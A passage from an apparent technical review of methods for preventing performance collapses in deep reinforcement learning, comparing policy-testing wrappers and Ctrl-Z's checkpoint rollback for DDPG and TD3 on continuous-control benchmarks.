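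Test episodes count towards the budget here because the agents also train on them, and the wrapper added only about 20% to the running time. But testing three candidates for five full episodes of 1,000 steps each would take 15,000 steps, while a whole round lasts 10,000. Ahmed and colleagues mention "short episodes", which would fit within a round but could miss falls that happen later.

Their own results also suggest that five episodes are too few. They varied the number of episodes per candidate for DDPG on Hopper and TD3 on Humanoid, using Three-Points in both cases. With 10 or 20 episodes, noise led to erratic updates. Runs with 50 to 100 did best, and runs with 200 improved slowly or hardly at all. But 50 episodes for each of three candidates would fit into a round of 10,000 steps only if episodes averaged fewer than 67 steps.

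In another experiment with 20 simulated robot arms, DDPG with Three-Points learned faster and fluctuated less than DDPG alone. For TD3, Ahmed and colleagues plot results on three PyBullet tasks and report similar gains in stability. The runs in the table last only a tenth as long as a standard TD3 run, which is too short to show whether the wrapper prevents the late collapses that Tessler and colleagues observed.

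### Evidence from other teams

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of instability in continuous control. Popular algorithms pass through "noisy neighborhoods", where a single update can change the return substantially. This supports the conservative method's practice of keeping exactly the weights it has tested.

Fujimoto and colleagues observed large dips in performance on Ant while developing TD7. The dips coincided with jumps in the critic's value estimates. Limiting the critic's targets to the range of values already seen in the data stabilised the estimates, so at least some collapses may be preventable without testing policies.

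No independent replication of conservative TD3 or EVEREST appears to exist. The closest work is by Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, who developed a related method at about the same time. After every 30 training episodes, it runs the current policy for 20 test episodes and compares their returns with those of every saved checkpoint. For each checkpoint, it calculates

$$\rho = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big(R^{(i)}_{\text{current}} > R^{(j)}_{\text{saved}}\big),$$

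the share of all pairs of episodes in which the current policy scored higher, with $M = 20$. If the lowest $\rho$ is below 0.1, training goes back to that checkpoint.

The rollback method keeps a new policy unless it looks clearly worse than the old one, whereas Conservative TD3 requires the new policy to look clearly better. The rollback threshold is very lenient. If two policies are equally good, $\rho$ falls below 0.1 in fewer than one comparison in 100,000. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 900, the average return has to fall by about 1,630 points before the expected $\rho$ reaches 0.1.

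Dasagi and colleagues chose this rank-based measure because a normal distribution often fitted the Hopper returns badly, and the shape of the returns' distribution changed during training. This confirms that the Welch test's normality assumption is doubtful on at least one of the tasks where Tessler and colleagues used the test.

The main experiments cover Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and Reacher, in which an arm has to reach a target. Each run lasted a million steps, including the test episodes, which the agent also trained on. To provoke instability, Dasagi and colleagues varied every setting at random between 50% and 150% of its usual value. Their method improved DDPG on five of the six tasks but made no significant difference to TD3. In a separate experiment with DDPG at twice the usual learning rate, it also helped agents recover from collapses.

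These results measure performance during training, with exploration noise, so they help show whether preventing collapses helps an agent learn. It apparently helps DDPG, which agrees with the reward profiling results. TD3 shows no sign of benefiting, even with settings chosen to cause trouble. However, the rollback method reacts only to very large drops and lets the target policy change between tests, so these results don't rule out that TD3 learns better when its critic evaluates a frozen policy.
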